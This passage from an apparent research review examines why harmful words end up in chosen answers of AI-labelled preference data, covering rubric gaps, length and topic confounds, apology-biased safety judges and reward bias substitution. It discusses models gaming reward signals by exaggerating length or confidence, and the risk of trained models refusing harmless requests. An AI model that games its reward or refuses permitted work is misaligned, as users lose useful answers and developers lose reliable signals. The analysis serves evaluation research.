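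Cao and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement is common. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of cases, but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%. The weights given to the attributes varied between judges (average correlation 0.61) but were stable for each judge.

So even if GPT-4 gave harm little weight in UltraFeedback, it may still have noticed which answer was more harmful, and a better rubric might have changed its choices. However, the 91.5% may somewhat overstate agreement, because it includes only comparisons where both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. Judges might also agree less about mild swearing than about harmfulness in general.

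A rubric is also an imprecise way to change a judge's priorities. Cao and colleagues put the six most important attributes for each dataset into a rubric. They compared this with a method that kept the judge's attribute comparisons and calculated new weights from the dataset's labels. With the same six attributes, the calculated weights matched the labels better than the rubric did for three of four judges and almost as well for the fourth. For one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved the match with the labels but moved the judge's weights further from the target weights. A developer who adds harm to a rubric therefore can't be sure how much weight the judge will give it.

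Judges also seem to apply standards that their rubric leaves out. Melikidze and colleagues tested three open models as judges for their version of UltraFeedback's method, whose ratings don't mention harm. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the judges scored between 0.81 and 0.93 out of 1, and each did better on safety than on factual accuracy. When GPT-4o judged Arena answers, it chose ethical refusals more often than users did, although its instructions didn't mention harm.

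So a judge may take harm into account even without a harm criterion, perhaps because of its safety training. But all of these judges are newer than the version of GPT-4 that labelled UltraFeedback, and none of these results is specifically about swearing.

### How much a missing harm criterion could explain

Leaving harm out of a rubric removes a reason to reject harmful words without adding a reason to prefer them. If nothing else affected the labels, chosen answers would contain about half of these words. They contain 44% in HH-RLHF, 54% in the first UltraFeedback version and 57% in the recalculated one. The missing criterion could therefore explain the rise from 44% to about 50%, roughly half of the difference between HH-RLHF and the recalculated version.

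In the first version, the remaining four points could easily be due to chance, so the missing criterion might be the whole explanation. In the recalculated version, something else may have favoured the words or the answers that contained them. UltraFeedback's helpfulness rating could have done this, because it reserves its top two scores for extensive or in-depth answers, which have more room for listed words.

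*Helpful or Safe?* interprets UltraFeedback's labels as a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety, because the labels matched two general-purpose scorers much better than a safety scorer. This fits the rubric explanation, but the safety scorer differed in training data as well as criterion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rubric's effect.

A better experiment would change only the rubric. Researchers could take UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer has more harmful words than the other, and have the same AI judge label them under three rubrics:

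- UltraFeedback's original ratings
- the original ratings plus a rule against harmful content
- the original ratings plus a rule against offensive language

Paid human raters would label the same pairs under the same three rubrics. Both groups would see the answers in random order.

If the missing criterion caused the reversal, people and the AI judge should treat harmful words similarly under the original rubric, and both should reject them more often under at least one of the added rules. If people reject these words under all three rubrics and the judge doesn't, the labeller matters more than the rubric. Comparing the two added rules would show whether a judge rejects words for harm, for swearing or for both.

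The experiment would need only about 230 pairs per rubric to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 57% to 44% in the share of pairs where the judge chose the answer with more harmful words. At Lambert's prices, the AI labels would cost less than ten dollars and the human labels about 700 dollars or more. Explaining the original counts would require the 2023 version of GPT-4, because testing a current judge would show only how rubrics affect labels today.

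## Topic, length and willingness to answer as hidden causes

In the recalculated version of UltraFeedback, chosen answers contain more than half of the harmful words, and the missing harm criterion does not explain why. The excess may come from a hidden cause, most obviously topic, length or willingness to answer, and not from how GPT-4 rates the words themselves.

### What a shared prompt rules out

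Answers about drugs or war are full of listed words, but topic alone need not create a gap. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and words that occur equally often in both cannot create one. A dataset consisting only of questions about heroin could still have an even split.

The prompt's topic can create a gap only when one answer engages with it more than the other. Suppose a user writes, "I've had three beers. Can I still take my sleeping pill?"

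- **Answer A:** "No, skip it tonight. Alcohol makes the drug stronger, and together they can slow your breathing enough to kill you. If you've already taken it and feel confused or very drowsy, treat it as an overdose and call for help."
- **Answer B:** "I can't advise on that. Everyone is different, so please ask a doctor or pharmacist."

If the word list includes "alcohol", "drug", "kill" and "overdose", A contains four listed words and B contains none. GPT-4 would almost certainly choose A under UltraFeedback's rubric. Most people would too, since A answers the question and might save the user's life. Yet counting listed words would make it look as if the labeller prefers harmful wording, because the chosen answer contains four of them.

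Hauptvogel and colleagues examined 2,414 pairs in the first version of UltraFeedback, and the chosen answers had 35 more harmful words in total than the rejected ones. Only nine pairs like the sleeping-pill one would account for that difference, and about 20 would account for the 79-word gap in the recalculated version.

Willingness to answer could also explain the slightly odd result in *Helpful or Safe?*, where a safety scorer rated UltraFeedback's rejected answer as safer a little more than half the time. An answer that declines to advise, like B, contains little that would lower its safety score. The word counts and the safety scores may therefore both reflect GPT-4's preference for fuller answers.

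In HH-RLHF, the same mechanism can push harmful words into the rejected replies. When a red-teamer asks for insults, the reply that engages with the request contains them and is rejected. But the crowdworkers disliked deflection as much as engagement with violent or illegal requests, and Movva and colleagues found deflection in 23% of pairs and such engagement in 9%. Engagement therefore probably helped a reply more often than it hurt. It can explain the surplus of harmful words in rejected replies only if those words are concentrated in replies to harmful requests, which seems likely but is unproven.

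In one pair from HH-RLHF, the dataset Oprea and Bâra analysed, both replies engage with a user who says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The chosen reply suggests that the user is drinking to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected reply says it is glad the user is enjoying themselves and asks how they feel when they don't drink. Both replies contain the word "alcohol" twice, so the word adds nothing to the gap between them, even though one discourages heavy drinking and the other approves of it.

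Oprea and Bâra also examined how a reward model scored this pair, using SHAP, which divides a model's score among the words in a text. "Alcohol" added 0.72 to the score of the chosen reply but only 0.14 to that of the rejected one. This is a single example, from a reward model rather than a person, but it is hard to describe that model as simply rewarding or penalizing the word.

### How much could length explain?

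Longer answers tend to contain more listed words. Suppose all answers contain one listed word per 1,000 words, and chosen answers average 200 words while rejected ones average 150. Chosen answers will then contain 200/150, or 1.33, times as many listed words. The recalculated version of UltraFeedback has the same ratio, with counts of 317 and 238. A labeller that ignored harmful words but preferred longer answers could have produced these totals.

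Those lengths are invented, however. The average UltraFeedback answer has 305 tokens. If chosen and rejected answers together also average 305, a ratio of 1.33 would require means of about 348 and 262 tokens. The first version's lower ratio, 235 to 200, would require means of about 330 and 280.

Measured gaps in human-labelled data are much smaller. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the mean lengths for HH-RLHF and for a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts:

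| Dataset | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 75.7 | 1.05 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 1.08 |

If UltraFeedback's length ratio were also 1.05, length would put about 284 of the 555 harmful words in chosen answers. An even split would put 277.5 there, and the actual count is 317, so length would explain less than a fifth of the excess.

The gap in UltraFeedback is probably wider than that, because GPT-4 seems to have rated long answers more favorably than the crowdworkers did. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared various models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. Some of that correlation may arise because better models write more, but it makes a substantial length gap in GPT-4's labels quite plausible. The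 mean lengths of UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers would show how much length can explain. The closer they are to 348 and 262, the less remains for other causes to explain.

Labellers do not always prefer longer answers, though. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which compared human and AI feedback, found no discernible difference in length between preferred and other answers in either the human or the AI rankings.

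Length makes the human-labelled result harder to explain. Chosen replies in HH-RLHF are 5% longer, so if chosen and rejected replies used harmful words at the same rate, the chosen ones would contain about 715 of the 1,395, but they contain 616. Chosen replies have 21% fewer harmful words than rejected ones in total, and about 25% fewer per token. The length difference seems reliable, since Oprea and Bâra found that chosen replies were 2.87 words longer on average, roughly equivalent to Park and colleagues' difference of 3.9 tokens.

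These sums assume that listed words occur at a steady rate, so an answer twice as long contains twice as many. The sleeping-pill pair shows why that assumption can fail. A has 40 words and B has 15, but repeating the advice to see a pharmacist would not have added any listed words to B. Totals can show whether length is a possible explanation, but we need to look at individual pairs to separate the effect of length from that of wording.

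### Separating the words from the length

The usual method is a regression that includes both, like the one behind Movva and colleagues' win-rate differences:

logit P(A chosen) = a + b·(feature difference) + c·(length difference)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 at 50% and about 0.41 at 60%. The feature difference could be the number of harmful words in A minus the number in B. The constant a allows for a preference for one position. The coefficients b and c are the effects of the feature and of length, each with the other held constant.

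It works well in the following invented case. In each of 100 pairs, one answer contains a harmful word and the other does not. The labeller ignores the word and picks the longer answer 60% of the time.

| The answer with the harmful word is | Pairs | Times it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 80 | 48 |
| Shorter | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 56 |

Overall, the answer with the harmful word wins 56% of the time, close to the 57% in the recalculated version of UltraFeedback. But it wins 60% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter, just as any other answer would. If we code each difference as 1 or −1, the regression gives b = 0 for the word and c = 0.41 for length, so the apparent preference for the word is explained by length.

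This problem can remain even when people and an AI judge label the same pairs. People who were indifferent to both length and wording would choose the answer with the harmful word in about 50 of these pairs, while the judge in the example would choose it in 56. The judge would seem more tolerant of harmful words than people are, even though the difference comes only from its preference for longer answers.

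Some AI judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions that 102 researchers had already judged, then fitted a separate regression for each labeller. Longer answers did slightly worse with the researchers, though the effect was not significant, and much better with two of the models, Gemma and Qwen. Length had little effect on the choices of Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to evaluate answers.

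All four judges also favoured answers with more unique content, much more strongly than the researchers did. A judge with this preference would tend to choose the sleeping-pill answer that names the dangers. An instruction meant to reduce length bias changed no more than about 3% of the judges' decisions, so a developer can't assume that adding a line to the rubric will remove the preference.

Hou and colleagues' regression for this dataset also includes a separate baseline for each model that wrote an answer, which a study of UltraFeedback would need too. UltraFeedback's 17 models vary greatly in quality, and a stronger one might give more accurate answers and also describe risks more frankly. If GPT-4 chose those answers for their accuracy, harmful words would appear to help them win. The baselines let the regression account for each model's general quality separately from the wording of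 its answers.

### What the regression cannot prove

Even a regression with length and model baselines cannot show that harmful words caused a choice, because it adjusts only for the variables it includes. In the sleeping-pill pair, A is better because it warns the user, and the warning happens to contain the listed words. If useful warnings and listed words always occur together, a regression cannot separate their effects on the labeller's choice.

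Adjusting for length can also remove too much. A full warning takes more words than a refusal to advise, so the regression may attribute the effect of the warning's information to its length. This is a reason to report results both with and without the adjustment, rather than treat the adjusted figure as the true one.

A better test of cause is to change the words and keep the information. A researcher could rewrite A to say that beer makes the pill stronger and that the two together can stop your breathing, then have the same labeller compare each version with B. If both versions win equally often, the harmful words weren't the reason for the labeller's choices. Yue and Vance used the same approach when they replaced "you" in news comments.

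Some evidence from HH-RLHF suggests that toxicity matters apart from length and refusals. A reward model that Oprea and Bâra trained on the text alone ranked 72% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 74% when they added a marker for refusals, 75% when they added length and 78% when they added a toxicity score. If toxicity were only a stand-in for length or refusal, it should not have helped more than either. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they added each signal separately and the toxicity score may have picked up other faults in a reply. The gains are also surprisingly large for a model that already had the whole text as input.

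Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn from a feature even if that feature did not cause people's choices. A reward model trained on many pairs like the sleeping-pill one could learn to reward the word "overdose" itself, even though none of the labellers cared about the word.

### When only one answer raises a topic

Two answers to the same prompt can be about different things. The clearest documented example comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers from a single language model. The model was told to write four answers with "diverse values" to each prompt, so the answers often differ in theme.

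Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising environmental sustainability had a win-rate difference of −34 points, one of the largest effects in any of the seven datasets. At equal length, these answers won only about a third of their pairs. This may not mean that the labellers disliked environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left.

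Movva and colleagues concluded that answers that brought up sustainability lost mainly because the topic was irrelevant to what people had asked. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another wanted help building a first website and was told to consider the environmental impact of their online presence.

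Some labellers seem to have been reacting to sustainability as a subject, as well as to its irrelevance. The dislike of sustainability varied significantly with labellers' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimated that the effect also varied between individuals, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If these individual effects are normally distributed, about one labeller in ten favoured the theme.

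Harmful words could easily produce the same kind of result. An answer that mentions murder in reply to a question about house plants deserves to lose, and a regression would record this as a dislike of the word "murder". In an answer about a murder trial, the same word is necessary. A single figure for the whole dataset averages these cases, so it may depend mostly on how often answers raise violent or sexual subjects unprompted. A reward model could also penalize the word on prompts where the subject matters. Movva and colleagues give the same warning about sustainability.

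### Measuring many gaps at once

A judge might differ from people in other ways besides how it responds to length and topic. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called Bridge for testing many possible differences together. They applied it to 47 measured features of the answers (covariates), using six AI judges and human ratings from Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, another test of language models.

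The method assumes that people and the judge both respond to an underlying human preference score, and that the judge's own score is shifted by features of the answers:

Z_judge = β·Z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₄₇x₄₇

Each x is a feature, such as length or sentiment, and each γ is the amount by which that feature shifts the judge's score relative to the human score. The human score can't be observed directly, so the researchers start from the judge's score. They find how likely the judge is to give each verdict, either from the model's internal probabilities or by asking it repeatedly, and convert these probabilities into a score. They then fit the β and γ values that best predict the human labels from the judge's scores and the features.

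For example, suppose a judge chooses A with 80% probability, which is a score of 1.39. Suppose also that β is 1, A is longer by one unit, and γ for length is 0.5. The estimated human score is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89, so people should choose A about 71% of the time. The judge and people agree on the winner, but the judge is too confident because it gives extra weight to length.

If none of the 47 tested features mattered, a 5% significance threshold would still flag two or three by chance on average, so Maia Polo and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests. They found systematic gaps between judges and people, and their adjusted scores matched human ratings better than the judges' original scores did. Adjusting the scores without using any features also improved the match, so some of the disagreement was about how confident the judge should be rather than about particular features.

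The number of harmful words could be one of the x's. Its γ would directly measure whether a judge favours such words more than people do when the other features are equal, which Hauptvogel and colleagues' totals cannot show. This γ would still be a correlation, for the same reasons as before.

Maia Polo and colleagues also argue that developers should correct judges where they differ from people, rather than remove every preference that looks like a bias. If people and a judge like detailed answers to the same degree, making the judge indifferent to detail would make it agree with people less. A developer therefore needs to know how people treat harmful words in the same answers before deciding that a judge favours those words too much.

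### Correcting one bias can create another

Hidden causes with small effects on labels can have large effects after training. The length gap in HH-RLHF is 5%, but when Park and colleagues trained a small model directly on the pairs, its answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. A small penalty for each token brought the length back close to what it was before this training, usually without making the answers worse in GPT-4's judgment.

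Such a fix can have side effects that the developer doesn't measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on UltraFeedback, subtracting zero, four or eight reward points for every 100 tokens. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift in both.

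Length, confidence and other superficial features tend to occur together in highly rated answers. If the reward model stops rewarding one of them, the chat model can still raise its score by exaggerating another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, or from a correction that has made the model worse. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the set would not help, because training leads the chat model to write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved.

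This demanding standard casts some doubt on a correction that looks very successful. After Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the Arena votes against refusals, their reward model got 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, up from 8.9%. Random guessing would get 25%. The model's scores on other subjects hardly changed. But RewardBench 2 is a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't show how a chat model trained against that reward model would behave. It might, for instance, start refusing harmless requests.

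A penalty for harmful words would carry a similar risk. In the sleeping-pill pair, it would lower the score of the answer that mentions an overdose but not the score of the one that declines to advise. A chat model trained with this penalty could become less vulgar but more evasive, and a count of harmful words would show only the drop in vulgarity. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward and tracking changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For harmful words, a developer should also track how often the model avoids the question.

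## Judgments that pass over the harmful content

In content neglect, harmful content makes little or no difference to the label. This goes further than a preference for long answers, because a labeller that favours length may still take harm into account. If GPT-4 neglected content when labelling UltraFeedback, harmful words could have ended up in the chosen answers without GPT-4 favouring or even considering them.

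### Two tests for content neglect

In one test, a researcher changes the harmful content and keeps the form. "Take the pension form to your aunt and ask her to sign it" becomes "Take the pension form home and sign it as your aunt." The sentences are about equally long and polite, but the second advises forgery, so a judge looking for harm should label them differently. In the other test, the researcher changes only the form, such as by adding an apology to the forgery advice, and the label should stay the same.

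Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a judge must pass both tests, and they measure two rates:

S = P(label stays the same, when only the form changes)

R = P(label changes, when the content changes enough to alter the right answer)

A judge that calls every answer safe has S = 1 and R = 0, so a researcher who tested only changes in form would think it perfect. A judge that changes its label after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

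Whether a change in wording counts as form or content depends on the rubric. Adding "damn" changes the form under a principle about illegal activity, but it changes the content under a principle about good manners. A judge whose rubric leaves out harm can ignore harm and still do its task.

Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. The judges correctly kept their labels after 94.5% of the edits to form, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits to content. They were particularly bad at noticing when a claim had become more certain, for example because the word "may" had been removed. Harmful content such as forgery is probably easier to spot than a missing "may", so we can't assume that these rates apply to judgments of harm.

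### How an apology makes an answer look safer

Most of the evidence on safety judges comes from changing the form of answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest covered sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Outside specialists marked the safer answer in the child sexual abuse pairs, and trained safety annotators did so in the others. Eleven AI judges, all from 2024 or earlier, then chose the safer answer in each pair or called a tie.

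The judges agreed with the experts on 62% to 71% of all pairs. By category, agreement ranged from 47% to 78%, and was highest for child abuse material and lowest for self-harm, where no judge reached 60%. Two specialists labelled each child abuse pair and agreed 97% of the time, so disagreement among the experts doesn't explain why the judges differed from them in that category.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions, though. When two answers were equally safe, the judges were supposed to call a tie, while the researchers encouraged the experts to pick the better-written or more useful one. A judge could therefore follow its instructions and still disagree with the expert label. The experts also had a detailed rubric with many examples, which the judges did not have.

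Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tested five artifacts, their term for changes that should not affect safety, in two ways. In the first test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the altered copy minus the share for the original. In the second test, they altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against another model changed. The table gives the range across the 11 judges, in percentage points. For position, a positive figure means the judge favoured the first answer.

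| Artifact | Change | Answer against its own copy | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | An apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Authority | A made-up source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Halo | A closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Verbosity | A longer version with the same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Position | The answers swap places | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

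The apology had the largest effect in the first test. GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model that labelled UltraFeedback, scored 97, meaning it almost always called the apologetic copy safer even though the harmful text was still there. GPT-4o scored 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Only two judges did not favour the apology. Command R Plus usually called a tie, and Command R preferred the copy without it.

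The 97 figure overstates the problem. When two answers contain the same harmful text, only the apology differs, so even a slight preference for apologies can decide every verdict. The second test is closer to real labelling because the answers also differ in content. In that test, the same judge's apology effect was 15 points. Something other than the apology decided most of the verdicts, but the effect is still large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

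In the verbosity test, rewording an answer at greater length without adding information barely affected the win rates and if anything lowered them. Judges that favour longer answers elsewhere may therefore be responding to the extra information. But the judges in this test were assessing safety rather than general quality, so a judge with UltraFeedback's rubric might react differently.

How often a judge agreed with people was a poor predictor of how much the artifacts would affect it. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall agreement, at 71%, but scored 66 on the apology test. Command R Plus was tied for the lowest, at 62%, and was the least affected by apologies. If most of the safe answers in a dataset open with an apology, a judge that rewards apologies will agree with the experts because of the apology rather than the answer's safety.

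Somewhat newer judges do better on the whole. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that most of their eight judges were barely affected when only the tone changed, although a few had serious blind spots. A rubric limited to content cut the worst error about tenfold. But judging in general has not become much more robust. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias outside safety. In it, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

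A judge's explanation of its verdict would not reveal the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad (2025) attached invented labels such as "expert" or "new" to answers, and two judges shifted their verdicts towards the answers with those labels. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and cited content instead.

### Can a panel of judges fix this?

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes. Their best panel combined Command R Plus, which mostly resisted the artifacts, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which favoured opposite positions. The panel was much less sensitive to the artifacts than a typical single judge, though apologies and position still affected it. It agreed with the experts on 70% of pairs, close to the rate of the best single judge.

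A panel helps only when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each mislabel 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of pairs, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If all three are wrong about the same pairs, the error rate stays at 20%. Nine of the 11 judges favoured apologies, so for this artifact most panels would be closer to making the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) also reports that safety judges share a blind spot, and recommends audits that do not rely on the judges.

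### Predicting labels without reading the answers

Another way to look for content neglect is to measure how well a content-blind probe predicts the labels. The probe is a simple predictor that uses only facts such as an answer's length and which model wrote it. If the probe scores as well as a judge that has read both answers, the judge's score is no evidence that reading them made any difference.

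Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit in a different paper also called *Style over Substance*. People watched a video clip and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and a judge had to predict their choice. The task was unrelated to safety. The table shows results for 1,625 pairs on a scale of 0 to 100 that resembles accuracy.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
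| Length only | 56.1 |
| Source only | 65.5 |
| Length and source | 65.8 |
| Trained judge that read both descriptions | 66.5 |
| Trained judge that also had the video and sound | 66.8 |

The probe with length and source was statistically indistinguishable from both trained judges, and access to the video made no detectable difference. Source was so informative because the seven systems that wrote the descriptions varied greatly in popularity. One won 79% of its pairs and another only 32%. Choosing the description from the system with the better record was right about two times in three. The judges did not know which system wrote each description, but each system had a recognisable style, and a simple word-counting program identified the system 99.5% of the time.

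Equal scores don't prove that the judges used the same shortcut, so Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs where people had preferred the system with the worse record. The trained judges still sided with the better record in 63% to 80% of them. That supports the shortcut explanation, but each pair had only one human label. Some of those labels must be mistakes, and a careful judge should disagree with them. A system's record also partly reflects real quality, so favouring a system that usually writes better descriptions is a reasonable guess, though it doesn't replace watching the video.

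Some safety data seems harder to predict from surface features. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that length alone predicted human labels no better than guessing on HH-RLHF (49%) and PKU's safety data (51%), so a judge that relied on length would do badly on both. Neither figure rules out a shortcut based on the source. Surface features are more informative in general preference data. Chen and colleagues could recover 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

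A judge can register the content and still give the wrong verdict. On LLMBar, a test designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its verdict. The classifier matched 84.6% of the labels, and 68.6% after they controlled for length and other surface features. The judges' internal states therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not use.

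The gain was much smaller on the safety data. Agreement rose from 60.8% to 64.7% on PKU's data and did not rise on HH-RLHF when the judges' verdicts were averaged over both answer orders. Either the judges had little unused information about harm, or these human labels are too noisy for a classifier to predict much better.

### Reacting to words and missing the harm

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's choices depended more on emotionally strong words than people's did, the opposite of what we would expect if AI judges passed over harmful words. The study used 5,000 pairs of sentences for which people and GPT-3 had each chosen the one that sounded more positive or more negative. It compared their choices with a third set, made by using a word list to pick the sentence in each pair with the stronger emotional vocabulary. GPT-3's choices correlated with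 this third set, but people's did not. The difference was greatest where one sentence had much stronger words than the other.

Some of Das and colleagues' examples suggest that people's choices may have been noisier than GPT-3's, although the paper concludes that GPT-3 judged more superficially. In one pair, a customer writes that a place is "not my #1 pick", and another expects to return when "in the mood for being treated like crap". People called the first comment more negative, and GPT-3 chose the second. GPT-3 seems to be right, and the word "crap" is a good clue that the second is more negative. A small model trained on the human choices predicted only 49% of new human choices, while one trained on GPT-3's choices predicted 66% of GPT-3's.

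In the same paper, ChatGPT often labelled social media posts as offensive when people had not. For example, people called the greeting "sup bitches" inoffensive, while ChatGPT labelled it "maybe".

It may seem odd that a judge could react too strongly to words like these and also miss harmful content, but both errors follow from relying on the same clue. Take 100 invented answers, 20 of them harmful, and a judge that flags an answer whenever it contains an alarming word:

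| | Alarming word: flagged | No alarming word: cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 15 | 5 |
| **Harmless** | 8 | 72 |

The judge flags eight harmless answers, such as a friendly one with a swear word, and clears five harmful ones, such as polite advice on forgery. It still labels 87 of the 100 answers correctly, with a kappa of 0.62, because alarming words and harm usually occur together. Only the answers that contain one without the other show that the judge's labels aren't based on harm.

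Real judges use more information than this, but their errors follow a similar pattern. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on bad advice in fields such as finance. Violence is easier to recognise from vocabulary than ruinous financial advice, which uses much the same words as good advice. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that safety judges depend on rough proxies for harm, such as whether the answer refuses, and they link this to the exaggerated caution of some safety-trained models. The apology effect may also contribute to judges' preference for ethical refusals over answers. But judges marked technical refusals down heavily, so if those apologise just as often, the effect can't be the main cause.

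None of this explains the word counts in UltraFeedback. A judge that treated alarming words as a sign of danger would reject the answers containing them. A judge that rewarded apologies would do the same, because it would favor refusals, which contain few such words. Content neglect could have produced the counts only if length or detail decided the labels, and favoring detail was already part of UltraFeedback's rubric.

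### Human raters who miss the difference

People can neglect harmful content too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants rated answers nearly the same whether the user's motive was innocent or malicious. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 US raters scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of requests on the same subject and compared each rater's two scores.

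In four of the pairs, the researchers considered one request worse than the other. In one pair, the first request asked for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asked for a story in which they abuse it for days, with its injuries described. One rater gave the first request 100 and the second 6. Across the four pairs, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points lower in 31 of 392 comparisons, or 7.9%.

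In another 65% of the comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other. This could be a milder form of neglect, but raters who give the first request 90 have little room to score the second higher.

The other three pairs tested the effect of form, because the requests in each pair meant the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. So some people fail each of the two tests for content neglect, at least occasionally.

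Ghafouri and colleagues think the reversed scores mostly come from people who had no real opinion and answered because they had to. They also think the large gaps between equivalent requests come from opinions people form on the spot, based on whatever wording stands out to them. Slips and unusual values are also plausible explanations. Reversals were most frequent, at 11.2%, on two questions about self-injury, one of which added that the user wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers took this addition as a sign of good intentions, but a suspicious rater might take it as an excuse. Without that pair, the reversal rate is 6.8%.

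The paper's best-known figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests, comes from a separate analysis. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent ones. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. They drew groups from all the raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half.

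The 18.6% is difficult to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. Replacing the full set of raters with the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 requests, and replacing it with the less consistent half flipped 11. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the total was about 150, the 18.6% combines both comparisons, and keeping only the more consistent raters flips about 11% of the labels. A random half of the raters would also flip some labels, especially for requests that score close to 50, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison.

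A more serious problem is that the measure treats any variation within a theme as inconsistency. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a score of 90 counts as perfectly consistent. A rater who gives 5 to a request for a helpline and 95 to a request for encouragement to self-harm counts as inconsistent, despite paying more attention to the content. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the most careful raters. This problem may also help explain why the "consistent" raters seem stricter, since people who rate nearly everything as harmful vary little in their scores.

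The evidence that people sometimes reverse the order of harm is therefore sounder than the 18.6% figure, but it rests on only seven pairs of requests in English, and one researcher decided which request in each pair was worse. The raters scored requests rather than answers, so the results don't show how often they would choose the more harmful of two answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. They suggest a simpler check, showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeats would catch raters who answer at random, but not those who consistently judge by tone. To find those, a developer would need pairs that differ in harm but not in tone, like the two sentences about the aunt's pension form.

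## What models learn when harmlessness is trained from AI labels

A labeller's choices affect users only through the models trained on them. Training can average out many of the labeller's mistakes, but it can also turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model. So a developer who knows how often an AI judge agrees with people still can't easily predict how the trained model will behave.

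### From a word's share to a reward

Imagine a reward model that can see only whether an answer contains a harmful word. In every pair, one answer contains such a word and the other doesn't, and the labeller chooses the answer with the word in a share p of the pairs. If g is the reward for the answer with the word minus the reward for the other, the average training penalty is:

penalty = −p·ln σ(g) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(g))

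The penalty is lowest when σ(g), the model's probability that the answer with the word wins, equals p. Solving for g gives:

g = ln(p/(1 − p))

Hauptvogel and colleagues' counts of harmful words lead to gaps in opposite directions:

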